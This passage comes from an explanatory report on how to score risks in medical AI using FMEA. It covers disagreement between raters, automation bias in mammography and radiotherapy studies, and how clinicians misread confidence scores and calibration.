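Two of the printed RPNs, 150 and 120, do not match their scores. The mistake could be in the RPNs or in the scores, since an occurrence score of 5 would give 150 in the first case and a score of 6 would give 120 in the second. This matters for the misplaced point because, with the earlier threshold of 125, the team would have to act on an RPN of 150 but not on one of 120.

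The misplaced isocentre could send radiation into the wrong part of the body and shares the highest severity in the table, yet its RPN of 81 is well under the threshold. Kisling and colleagues also gave this error a severity of 9, but they set the detection score at 8 before adding their checks, and their RPNs ranged from 216 to 504 depending on the cause. The tool had developed in the meantime, so some of the difference may be real. With a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 3, a detection score of 4 gives an RPN of 108 and a 5 gives 135. A single point in the team's estimate of what people will notice can therefore decide whether it has to act on a very serious error.

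The wrong target outline ranks first because it has by far the highest occurrence score, although four of the other errors are more severe. This is probably the best argument in the table for keeping likelihood in the score, because a model that often gets the target wrong gives clinicians many opportunities to approve a bad outline. A team that sorted these errors by severity alone would put the one linked to automation bias in the lower half of the list.

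### Whether another team would agree

If RPNs were measurements, people scoring the same errors should get similar numbers. *Evaluating Risk in Treating Prostate Cancer with Radiation* reports moderate agreement among five physicians who scored 173 failure modes. The intraclass correlation of their RPNs, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, was 0.626 (95% confidence interval 0.505 to 0.725). This was a fairly easy test, because two teams that each wrote their own list of errors would have more room to differ.

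Nair and colleagues asked four large language models to suggest failures that the earlier analyses of the Planning Assistant had missed. The models produced 190 suggestions, and 79 remained after the team removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. The experts had evidently left some failures off their lists despite thirty hours of meetings. However, only three of the new failures exceeded the threshold of 125, and all three involved unclear responsibility for checking the output.

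The language models and the experts also scored these 79 failures separately, and the mean RPN was 110 for the models and 36 for the experts. Their occurrence scores were similar, but the models gave a mean severity of 7.3 against the experts' 4.1, and a mean detection score of 5.4 against 2.8. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. When several models suggested the same failure, the team kept the version with the highest RPN, and the team members had not used a common prompt. The experts' expertise alone does not show that their scores were right, since nobody had counted how often staff notice these failures.

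Defenders of FMEA can reply that it is a tool for discussion and that its numbers were never measurements. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* gives the purpose as finding weaknesses in a process. Gilmore had a team of seven at a UK radiotherapy centre score the failures in a lung cancer service independently, then agree on final scores face to face. If one person gives a detection score of 3 and another gives an 8, they may know different things about how the clinic works, and finding out why they disagree could be more useful than settling on a 5.

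Teams can also reach similar conclusions even when their scores differ. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis* (2025), eight European centres scored a hypothetical, fully automated radiotherapy workflow. They rated the points where people interact with the system as riskier than its technical parts, and worried about whether staff could judge its output correctly. The Texas teams had similar concerns.

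A good discussion can also lead to practical safeguards. Nealon, Court and Douglas (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Checklist*, used the 290-mode analysis to write a checklist for reviewing automated plans. In a test of the revised version, reviewers found an average of 3.5 errors with it and 2.9 without. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

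This defence is reasonable as long as the team uses the scores only to start a conversation. But once it uses a threshold of 125 to pick 21 of 290 failures for action, it is treating the scores as measurements. A team that wants a threshold should at least find out how much its scores depend on who gave them. It could borrow the design of *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021), which had thirteen professionals at two institutions score the same 87 failures and compared the results by institution and profession.

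### Guessing how vigilant people will be

Detection is the least reliable of the three scores for model outputs. An engineer can test how reliably a pressure sensor reports a leak, but when the safeguard is a clinician checking an outline, the detection score is often a guess about how closely the clinician will look on a busy afternoon, after hundreds of outlines that were fine.

It can even be unclear whose vigilance the detection score describes. In the table of seven errors, the wrong target outline scores 9 for occurrence, which seems to describe how often the software fails, and 6 for detection, which seems to describe how likely people are to miss the error. Automation bias is then part of the 6 and has no separate score. A team could also write the row as "clinician approves a wrong outline". The occurrence score would then combine how often the model is wrong with how often the clinician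 misses it, and the detection score would cover only later checks, such as a second clinician's review. Either version can work, but a team that mixes them may count the clinician's vigilance twice or leave it out. Multiplying the scores also ignores the possibility that people check less carefully when the model is rarely wrong.

Measured detection rates can differ considerably from the guesses. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five physicists to review twenty automatically generated prostate plans, five of which contained wrong entries, and reported that they caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions. On the AAPM scale, missing a fifth of the errors corresponds to a detection score of about 9. Kisling and colleagues had given a similar prescription error a 7, and it has a 3 in the 2023 table. Those scores may also allow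 for checks by other staff, and five reviewers from one institution are a small sample, but neither easily explains a gap between 3 and 9.

Some of the plans also had the wrong safety margin around the target. Two physicists did not check the margins and missed every error. The other three found every error but raised many false alarms, accepting only 13%, 31% and 63% of the cases with a correct margin. No single detection score describes this well, because an average would hide the difference between the two groups and the scale cannot record false alarms, which could lead colleagues to ignore a reviewer's warnings.

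The outline errors in the table of seven had detection scores of 5 and 6, which on the AAPM scale mean that people would miss about 2% to 5% of them. But when Nealon and colleagues planted such errors, physicists caught hardly any. If the only safeguard is a person checking a model's output, it would be more cautious to score detection as 10 and lower the score only if a test justifies it.

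## Automation bias as a failure mode

Automation bias makes people check a model's outputs less carefully. This weakens the main safeguard in systems that rely on a person to catch wrong outputs. People may follow a wrong output (a commission error) or miss a problem the model did not flag (an omission error).

A clinician can reject a tumour outline that includes healthy bowel, but when the model fails to mark a lymph node, there is no outline to check. An outline that stops short of the tumour's edge involves both kinds of error, since the clinician accepts the outline and overlooks the tumour beyond it. It probably belongs with the omissions, because the clinician can only catch it by noticing tissue that the model left unmarked.

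Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, needs its own row in the FMEA table because measures that make users more sceptical of wrong outputs may also make them more sceptical of right ones.

### The usual row

A use FMEA often deals with automation bias in a row like this:

| Possible use error | Potential harm | Risk control |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts incorrect output | Wrong treatment | User reviews output before accepting it |

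This control relies on the user reviewing the output properly, which is the behaviour that has failed. For the FDA's autoinjector, the equivalent would be to list "user holds the button for 10 seconds" as the safeguard against users who let go too early.

The row can also distort the scores, because a team may lower the detection score to account for a review, even though the row describes a failure of that same review. "Incorrect output" covers both an outline that extends into an obviously healthy organ and a missing node that few people would spot, so one score cannot fit both.

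### How often a wrong output gets through

The rate of uncaught errors is:

P(uncaught error) = P(model wrong) × P(user wrong | model wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is how often users go wrong on the cases that the model gets wrong. This equals their general error rate, P(user wrong), only if their errors have nothing to do with the model's. Analysts may be tempted to use the general rate anyway, because figures for people working without the model are easier to find.

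In an invented example, 1,000 scans each contain a finding, and the model misses 100 of them. Readers working alone miss 20% of all the findings but 35% of the 100 that the model misses, because faint or unusual findings tend to be hard for both the readers and the model. When readers see the model's output, they miss 50% of those 100.

| Assumption about the reader | Share of the model's 100 misses that the reader also misses | Uncaught cases |
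|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent of the model's | 20% | 20 |
| Works alone, and finds the same cases hard | 35% | 35 |
| Works with the model's output | 50% | 50 |

An analyst who multiplied the general rates would expect 20 uncaught cases, but the real number is 50. Of the 30 extra cases, 15 come from shared difficulty and 15 from automation bias caused by the aid. Eliminating automation bias would still leave 35 uncaught cases, and reducing those would require a different kind of check, such as another type of scan.

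The model may still be worth using. Readers alone miss 165 of the 900 findings that the model detects. If the model's marks reduce those misses to 90 (also an invented figure), total misses fall from 200 to 140, even though the aid adds 15 misses.

This reasoning comes from *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), which treats a person reading mammograms (breast X-rays) and a computer aid as two components of one system, as engineers do with backup hardware. If the two examine each case separately, the probability that both miss it is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. In the invented example, the product is 0.02 and the covariance is 0.015, which gives the 35 cases in 1,000. If the covariance were negative, each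 would tend to catch what the other misses, so an aid with a mediocre average miss rate could be more useful than one with a better rate that fails on the same cases as its users.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep their own judgement separate from the aid's marks. Their more general model therefore gives the reader two miss rates, one for when the aid is right and one for when it is wrong. In their hypothetical example, 90% of the cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. Readers miss 14% of the easy cancers when the aid is right and 18% when it is wrong. For the difficult cancers, these rates are 40% and 90%. The overall miss rate is 18.9%. Making the aid fail ten times less often on the easy cases lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

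This is a good reason to split rows by difficulty in a use FMEA. "Clinician approves wrong kidney outline" and "clinician approves wrong outline of a tumour with an indistinct edge" look alike in a table, but the second error could be far more common and depend far more on what the model drew.

Strigini and colleagues themselves point out that a large gap between the two miss rates does not prove that the aid influenced anyone. A group of "difficult" cases may contain some that both the reader and the aid get right and some that both get wrong, with the reader's result the same whatever the aid displays. Separating the aid's influence from the difficulty of the cases requires people to read the same cases without the aid.

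### Cancers that an early aid missed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, compared readers' decisions with and without a tool that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that the tool made no significant difference to their average performance. Alberdi's team assembled a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the tool had failed on 20 of those, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. Twenty readers judged the cases with the tool's marks, and 19 others did so without them.

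| Type of case | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, wrongly marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers without the aid missed 10% of the cancers that it had marked correctly and 54% of those it had left unmarked, so much of the problem is that the same cancers are hard for both the readers and the aid. But readers with the aid missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, 25 percentage points more. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Excluding those, readers missed 67% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 46% without it.

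The readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly. Alberdi and colleagues also suspect that some noticed an abnormality but took the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. This would be understandable, because earlier evaluations had found that the tool placed about two marks on every case, most of which meant nothing, so a film with no marks seemed informative.

The researchers designed the unaided study only after seeing the aided results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The aided readers also did slightly worse on correctly marked cancers and slightly better on healthy patients, as one would expect if they were less inclined to call patients back. That could explain part of the difference, although the drop was much larger where the aid had marked nothing.

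The questionnaire answers are perhaps more worrying for anyone who relies on users to notice a failing model. The tool missed about two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with roughly 30% in the earlier trial. Of the ten readers who replied, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five said its marks were more useful than before.

The group later reanalysed the 50-reader trial in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) and warned that common ways of assessing computer aids can overlook cases where the aid makes decisions worse.

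### More recent experiments

Mammography software has since moved to machine learning. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment from this period. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

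| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are alarming, but they do not measure automation bias alone. The experiment had no comparison with unaided reading, as its authors acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. It gives the formula's P(user wrong | model wrong), at about 80%, 75% and 55%, but cannot separate the effect of difficult images from the effect of the suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures cannot be generalised directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

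*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, judged the same cases with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that their rate of fixations (pauses of the gaze) on those cases also fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

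The software's false alarms had no such effect. On the 14 healthy cases it wrongly marked, readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. All the readers did the unaided round first, so they may have become more reluctant to call patients back by the second, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The software was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than anyone would accept in a clinic. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI. Even so, a 32-point drop among experienced screeners is hard to dismiss.

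Attention may explain both the benefit and the harm. In another study, 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent less time on the rest of the breast. This shift helps when the AI's marks are right, but a cancer the model missed will be in the area that gets less attention.

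Experience seems to protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, however, erred on more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. They were responding to an assessment of the whole image, which may be harder to set aside than a mark. The pattern is plausible but is based on few readers.

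Automation bias can look much smaller when researchers count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions. The AI improved their performance overall. The automation bias rate was about 7%, but it included only cases in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate, and left out those in which the expert was wrong both times. This measure is closer to the 15 cases in the invented example, while Dratsch's is closer to the 50, so an analyst needs to know which kind of figure a study reports before copying it into a table.

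The evidence on advice from language models is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text makes people more accepting, but reports no study that had tested this directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with doctors training in breast imaging, counted automation bias whenever a doctor's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. On its own, that rule would also count doctors who would have made the same mistake without the AI. A manufacturer of a product that gives this kind of advice should therefore do its own measurement of the automation bias rate and include a comparison without the AI.

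### Operators, drivers and the rejection of good advice

The closest evidence on operators comes from military research. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. Automation bias occurred in 9.0% of cases for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets, though less prone to automation bias, did not seem any more willing to take good advice. An earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), used a similar before-and-after design and also varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm.

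These results suggest that under-reliance deserves as much attention as automation bias in some jobs. They may not transfer well to the operator with a list of ranked alarms, who never makes an initial judgement about the alarms near the bottom, and they apply even less to a driver whose car is already steering. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) cites a closer parallel, the 2009 Turkish Airlines crash, which killed nine people after an altitude instrument failed. Over-reliance on the autopilot may have been partly responsible. An accident can show that an error is possible, which is enough to give it a row in the FMEA, but it can't show how often the error happens.

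People also readily correct machines in some settings. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers who reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a colleague. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0% with a colleague) because the AI raised more false alarms.

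The wider literature is similarly mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing realistic work. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check properly. This may explain the results from online workers, but not those from professional mammogram readers.

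### Why the rate belongs to no single step

When a patient skips the click of an autoinjector, an observer may be able to see why at that step, but how often a clinician misses a short outline depends on many earlier events.

How often people catch a model's errors depends partly on the model's record. Iuzzolino and colleagues had people check a classifier's labels. Those who saw only labels to which the system gave high confidence changed fewer of them and trusted the system more afterwards. Improving a model could therefore make people less likely to catch each remaining error. Suppose an update halves the misses in the invented example from 100 to 50, but readers now overlook 70% of them instead of 50%. Uncaught cases would fall from 50 to 35, when the team might have expected 25. Strigini and colleagues point out, however, that missed cancers may be too rare for readers to notice any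 improvement and relax.

People miss more targets when targets are uncommon. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the Harvard vision researcher Dr Wolfe's estimate that only about 0.4% of a North American screening population has the disease, whereas half of Alberdi's cases had cancer. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, accurate computer aids reduce the tendency to miss uncommon targets, but inaccurate ones lead people to miss more cancers. An experiment that packs many errors into an afternoon may therefore give a misleading rate for a clinic where a serious error occurs once a month.

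Workload also affects automation bias. When Rosbach and colleagues put half of their experts' estimates under time pressure, wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. In outlining software, an awkward drawing tool in the "correct" step can therefore cause errors in the "approve" step.

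Finally, users change over time. Strigini and colleagues expected that readers might grow complacent or get better at spotting the aid's failures. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. A rate that a manufacturer measures before launch could be too high or too low a year later.

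### How well the proposed controls work

**Deciding before seeing the output** is a control that preserves the user's independent judgement. The readers in Alberdi's study were instructed to look at the films before the aid's marks, but nothing in the set-up ensured that they did. Software can enforce the order by hiding the output until the user has recorded a decision.

Even then, people can abandon a correct decision, as some of the cadets and pathologists did. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists judged mammograms before seeing the AI's output. Some then changed their BI-RADS category because the AI's output showed something they had overlooked, which is how the tool should work. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

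Deciding before seeing the model's output does not protect against a mistake that the person and the model share. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found in the same pathology experiment that experts leaned more towards the AI's prediction when it resembled their own mistaken estimate, and tended to become more confident when the two agreed (*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*). Deciding first can therefore reduce the aid's influence, but it will not catch many of the 35 cases that are hard for both the expert and the model.

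Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, features such as heatmaps and similar past cases improved understanding and accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or led users to rely too much on the AI. A manufacturer should therefore test each explanation before listing it in the risk-control column. RSNA reports that Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, but users may not understand the number.

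Training is probably worthwhile as a supplement to other controls. Alberdi's readers were trained on how often the tool placed marks and shown examples of where it tended to mark the wrong things, but they still did worse on the cancers it missed. The cadets' lower rate is more encouraging, but they differ from the public in many ways besides training. Professional experience helped in several of the experiments, but it takes years to acquire, so a manufacturer cannot provide it through a course.

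Taib's team wants vendors to prioritise reducing missed cancers, since readers seemed able to dismiss false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the team wants this done without adding marks, because cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Adding marks may have another drawback, because users have more reason to trust a model when it marks nothing if it marks nearly everything else.

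*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that withholding doubtful outputs helped overall but increased false negatives. In radiotherapy, a missing outline should at least come with a clear message that the model could not draw it, so that nobody mistakes the gap for a healthy result.

### A better row

The row below is for the short tumour outline. The conditions and limits are hypothetical.

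| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Check both ends of the tumour outline and correct them |
| Model output | Outline stops at least 1 cm above the lower end of the tumour |
| Possible use error | Clinician approves it without extending it (omission error) |
| Likely causes | Tumour's edge is faint; recent outlines were good; extending the outline means redrawing each slice |
| How often the model does this | Measured on the clinic's own scans, separately for clear and faint edges |
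| How often clinicians then miss it | Measured on those same scans, with and without the model's outline |
| Conditions of the measurement | Clinicians with six months' use; ten minutes per patient; one short outline in 50 |
| Risk controls | Clinician marks the top and bottom of the tumour before the outline appears; software blocks approval if the two differ by more than 5 mm; one stroke extends the outline over several slices |
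| Opposite error | Clinician extends a correct outline into healthy tissue |
| Evaluation | Simulated review session with planted short outlines; yearly repeat, and after each software update |

The block on approval improves on "clinician reviews outline" because it still works if the clinician's attention lapses after marking the two ends. It requires two clicks instead of a complete drawing, so it preserves most of the model's time savings. But it will fail when the clinician and the model both put the lower end too high, which is most likely when the edge is faint. The team can roughly estimate how often that would happen from the unaided measurement.

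The table still leaves out some of what the team needs to know. The row describes one set of conditions, and an update that makes short outlines rarer could also change how often clinicians miss them. An FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, but this error requires two that depend on each other. The table also doesn't record what the model gets right. In the invented example, readers who ignored the model completely would eliminate the 15 misses it causes, which would make the row for automation bias look much better, but they would also miss 75 findings that its marks would have helped them catch.

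## Misread confidence scores as a failure mode

Displaying the model's confidence beside each output can help counter automation bias by showing users which outputs need a closer look. This only helps if users understand the number, and a "90" can stand for several different quantities.

### What the number may mean

Suppose a model raises a gas alarm in the operator's control room. The designer could put any of the following beside it.

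| Display | What it means |
|---|---|
| Raw score: "0.90" | The model's internal output on a scale from 0 to 1. Alarms with higher scores are usually more likely to be genuine, but 0.90 need not mean 90% |
| Calibrated probability: "90%" | About 90% of past alarms with this figure were genuine |
| Risk over a period: "90% in 30 days" | About 90% of pumps in this condition leak within 30 days |
| Rank: "1st of 40" | The model scored this alarm above the other 39, though all 40 could be false |
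| Flag: a red dot | The score passed a cut-off that the manufacturer or the site chose |

If the designer shortens "90% in 30 days" to "90%" to save space, the operator may think the pump is probably leaking already. Ranking alarms can also mislead the operator on a quiet day, because one alarm is always ranked first even if none is urgent.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use the example of a weather model. It should rain on about 80% of the days for which the model gives an 80% probability of rain. Neural networks are often overconfident, so perhaps only 70% of the predictions they make with 90% confidence are correct.

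The expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of the mismatch. Developers sort the outputs into bins by confidence and find the gap between stated confidence and observed frequency in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented alarms.

| Displayed confidence | Alarms | Genuine | Share genuine | Gap (points) | Gap × share of all alarms |
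|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 500 | 350 | 70% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 5 | 1.5 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 7.5 percentage points.

Developers can often make confidence scores more reliable by adjusting them to match past results. Nizri and colleagues did this with their rain model and cut its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 8.9 points to 0.8, but the model's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

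A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score. In the invented example, 730 of the 1,000 alarms are genuine, so a model that displayed 73% beside every alarm would have an ECE of zero but would not help the operator choose between them. A useful score also has to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. Because the ECE is an average over all cases, a model that is overconfident on children's scans and underconfident on adults' could look well calibrated.

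### Four misreadings as rows

The most predictable misreadings fit easily into a use FMEA.

| Possible use error | Example | Potential harm | Risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a raw score as a probability | Operator takes 0.90 to mean that 90% of such alarms are genuine, when 60% are | A more likely leak waits | Replace the raw score with a calibrated probability |
| Reads confidence in a label as severity of disease | Clinician takes "cancer, 55%" for a mild case | Treatment starts late | Display severity separately, or state that the model does not assess it |
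| Reads a missing flag as absence of disease | Clinician assumes an unmarked lymph node is healthy, when the model never assesses nodes | Disease goes untreated | Label the area "not assessed" |
| Reads sensitivity as the chance that a flag is right | Clinician takes "90% sensitivity" to mean that nine flags in ten are right | Healthy patients have needless biopsies | Display how many flags in 100 are right at this clinic |

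The last error is easy to make because the correct figure depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the model flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity).

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No flag | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags are correct, or 15.5%. Healthy patients outnumber patients with the disease by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. A clinician who expected 90% of flags to be correct would expect about 104 real cases, nearly six times the actual number. The absence of a flag is fairly reassuring, since only 2 of the 884 unflagged patients have the disease, but this assumes the model screens for that disease.

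A designer could do this arithmetic for the user. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has registered a randomised trial of this approach, in which clinicians assess written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Some see the model's ordinary predicted probability, and others see a "post-test" probability that combines the model's output with how likely the disease was beforehand.

### How people use displayed confidence

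*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which pilots were less likely to follow a system blindly if they could see its confidence change in real time. In medicine, the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

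*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the running case. Four cancer specialists with 7 to 18 years' experience corrected a model's outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again with a coloured uncertainty map laid over the scan. The colours showed how much the outputs of ten versions of the model, trained on overlapping sets of patients, differed at each point.

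The largest change was in areas of low uncertainty, where the specialists made 50% fewer edits to the prostate outlines. Rogowski and colleagues had expected them to concentrate on the uncertain areas. Three of the four specialists also saved between 14% and 33% of their time (the fourth only estimated the time taken). There was no clear trend for the rectum. One specialist did not find the map helpful, yet this person's ratings of the outlines changed the most.

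It is hard to tell whether this was an improvement, because the study did not test which of the missing edits were necessary. The map may have stopped the specialists from making pointless adjustments to good outlines, or it may have discouraged corrections that patients needed. The specialists also all worked without the map first, so some of the time saved may have come from practice.

Rezaeian and colleagues asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images, first alone and then with increasingly detailed output from a model that was right 81% of the time. When the model's confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust but led to over-reliance and worse diagnoses. The results support this only weakly, because the rise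 in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.169).

The accuracy figures are also odd. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high scores (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low scores (p = 0.675). The two estimates should be about equally precise, so the larger drop should have the smaller p-value. The numbers would fit almost perfectly if the two p-values had been swapped. In that case, clinicians did worse on images with low scores, perhaps because those images were harder, and there would be little evidence that high scores reduced accuracy. An analyst should not cite this study as proof of over-reliance without asking its authors whether the p-values were swapped.

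Lester and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with pharmacists who checked medication. Those with a "black-box" AI that gave no information about its uncertainty took longest to respond and did worse when its advice was bad. Displaying uncertainty could cause unnecessary double-checks, but the researchers thought these preferable to giving a patient the wrong medicine. This is probably the best evidence for using a confidence display as a risk control, at least for a task with a clear right answer.

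*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes two earlier experiments with drivers that had conflicting results. In one, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased trust and awareness of the situation. In the other, drivers who saw uncertainty as abstract bars trusted the automation less but took control sooner. Lower trust could be a good result if the car is about to make a mistake, so a designer who measured only trust might choose the wrong display.

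### Good scores, bad scores and the user's own confidence

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading confidence labels affect people's use of AI advice. In the the study, 184 members of the public solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and decided whether to change their answers. The advice was right half the time and came with high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice had high confidence and wrong advice had low confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

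The study calls the first condition "well-calibrated", but this is not the frequency calibration that the ECE measures. No manufacturer could give every wrong output low confidence without knowing in advance which outputs were wrong. A calibrated model is still wrong on one in ten of the outputs it displays at 90% confidence. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to a best case than to what a well-calibrated product would achieve.

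The misleading labels affected under-reliance most. Fregosi and colleagues measured how strongly people whose first answer was wrong tended to reject correct advice, on a scale where 1 means they rejected it as often as they accepted it. The figure was 0.54 with helpful labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. The matching figure for giving up a right answer for wrong advice rose much less, from 0.14 to 0.46. An FMEA team that considered only false reassurance would miss the larger effect of people rejecting good advice because its confidence was low.

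Even a well-calibrated probability may not affect decisions as intended. In the rain experiment by Nizri and colleagues, 150 online workers each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration alone did not bring their decisions closely into line with the forecasts, but a further correction did. It adjusts for people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the researchers' formula, people respond to a displayed 90% as if it were about 79%, so the corrected system displays 90% when the true figure is about 79%. Participants reported about the same trust whichever version they saw.

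Showing a confidence score higher than the true figure may be acceptable when someone is planning a picnic, but it would be hard to defend in a clinic. A clinician who took the score literally, or compared it with the hospital's own records, would find the model overconfident. It would probably be better to keep the true figure, change the wording to something like "about 4 in 5 outputs like this are right", and then test whether people use it properly.

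Some people may barely respond to a confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, found that confidence displays led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The tasks and displays differed, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Another option is to show a list of possible labels that has a chosen probability of including the right one, but according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), it is still unclear how such lists affect decisions compared with other displays.

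Displayed confidence can also change how sure users are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's own confidence moved towards the AI's, which helped some and harmed others. For example, a clinician who is right 70% of the time but feels 85% sure may feel 90% sure after seeing a score of 95%, and so have even less reason to ask a colleague for a second look.

### New rows that the display creates

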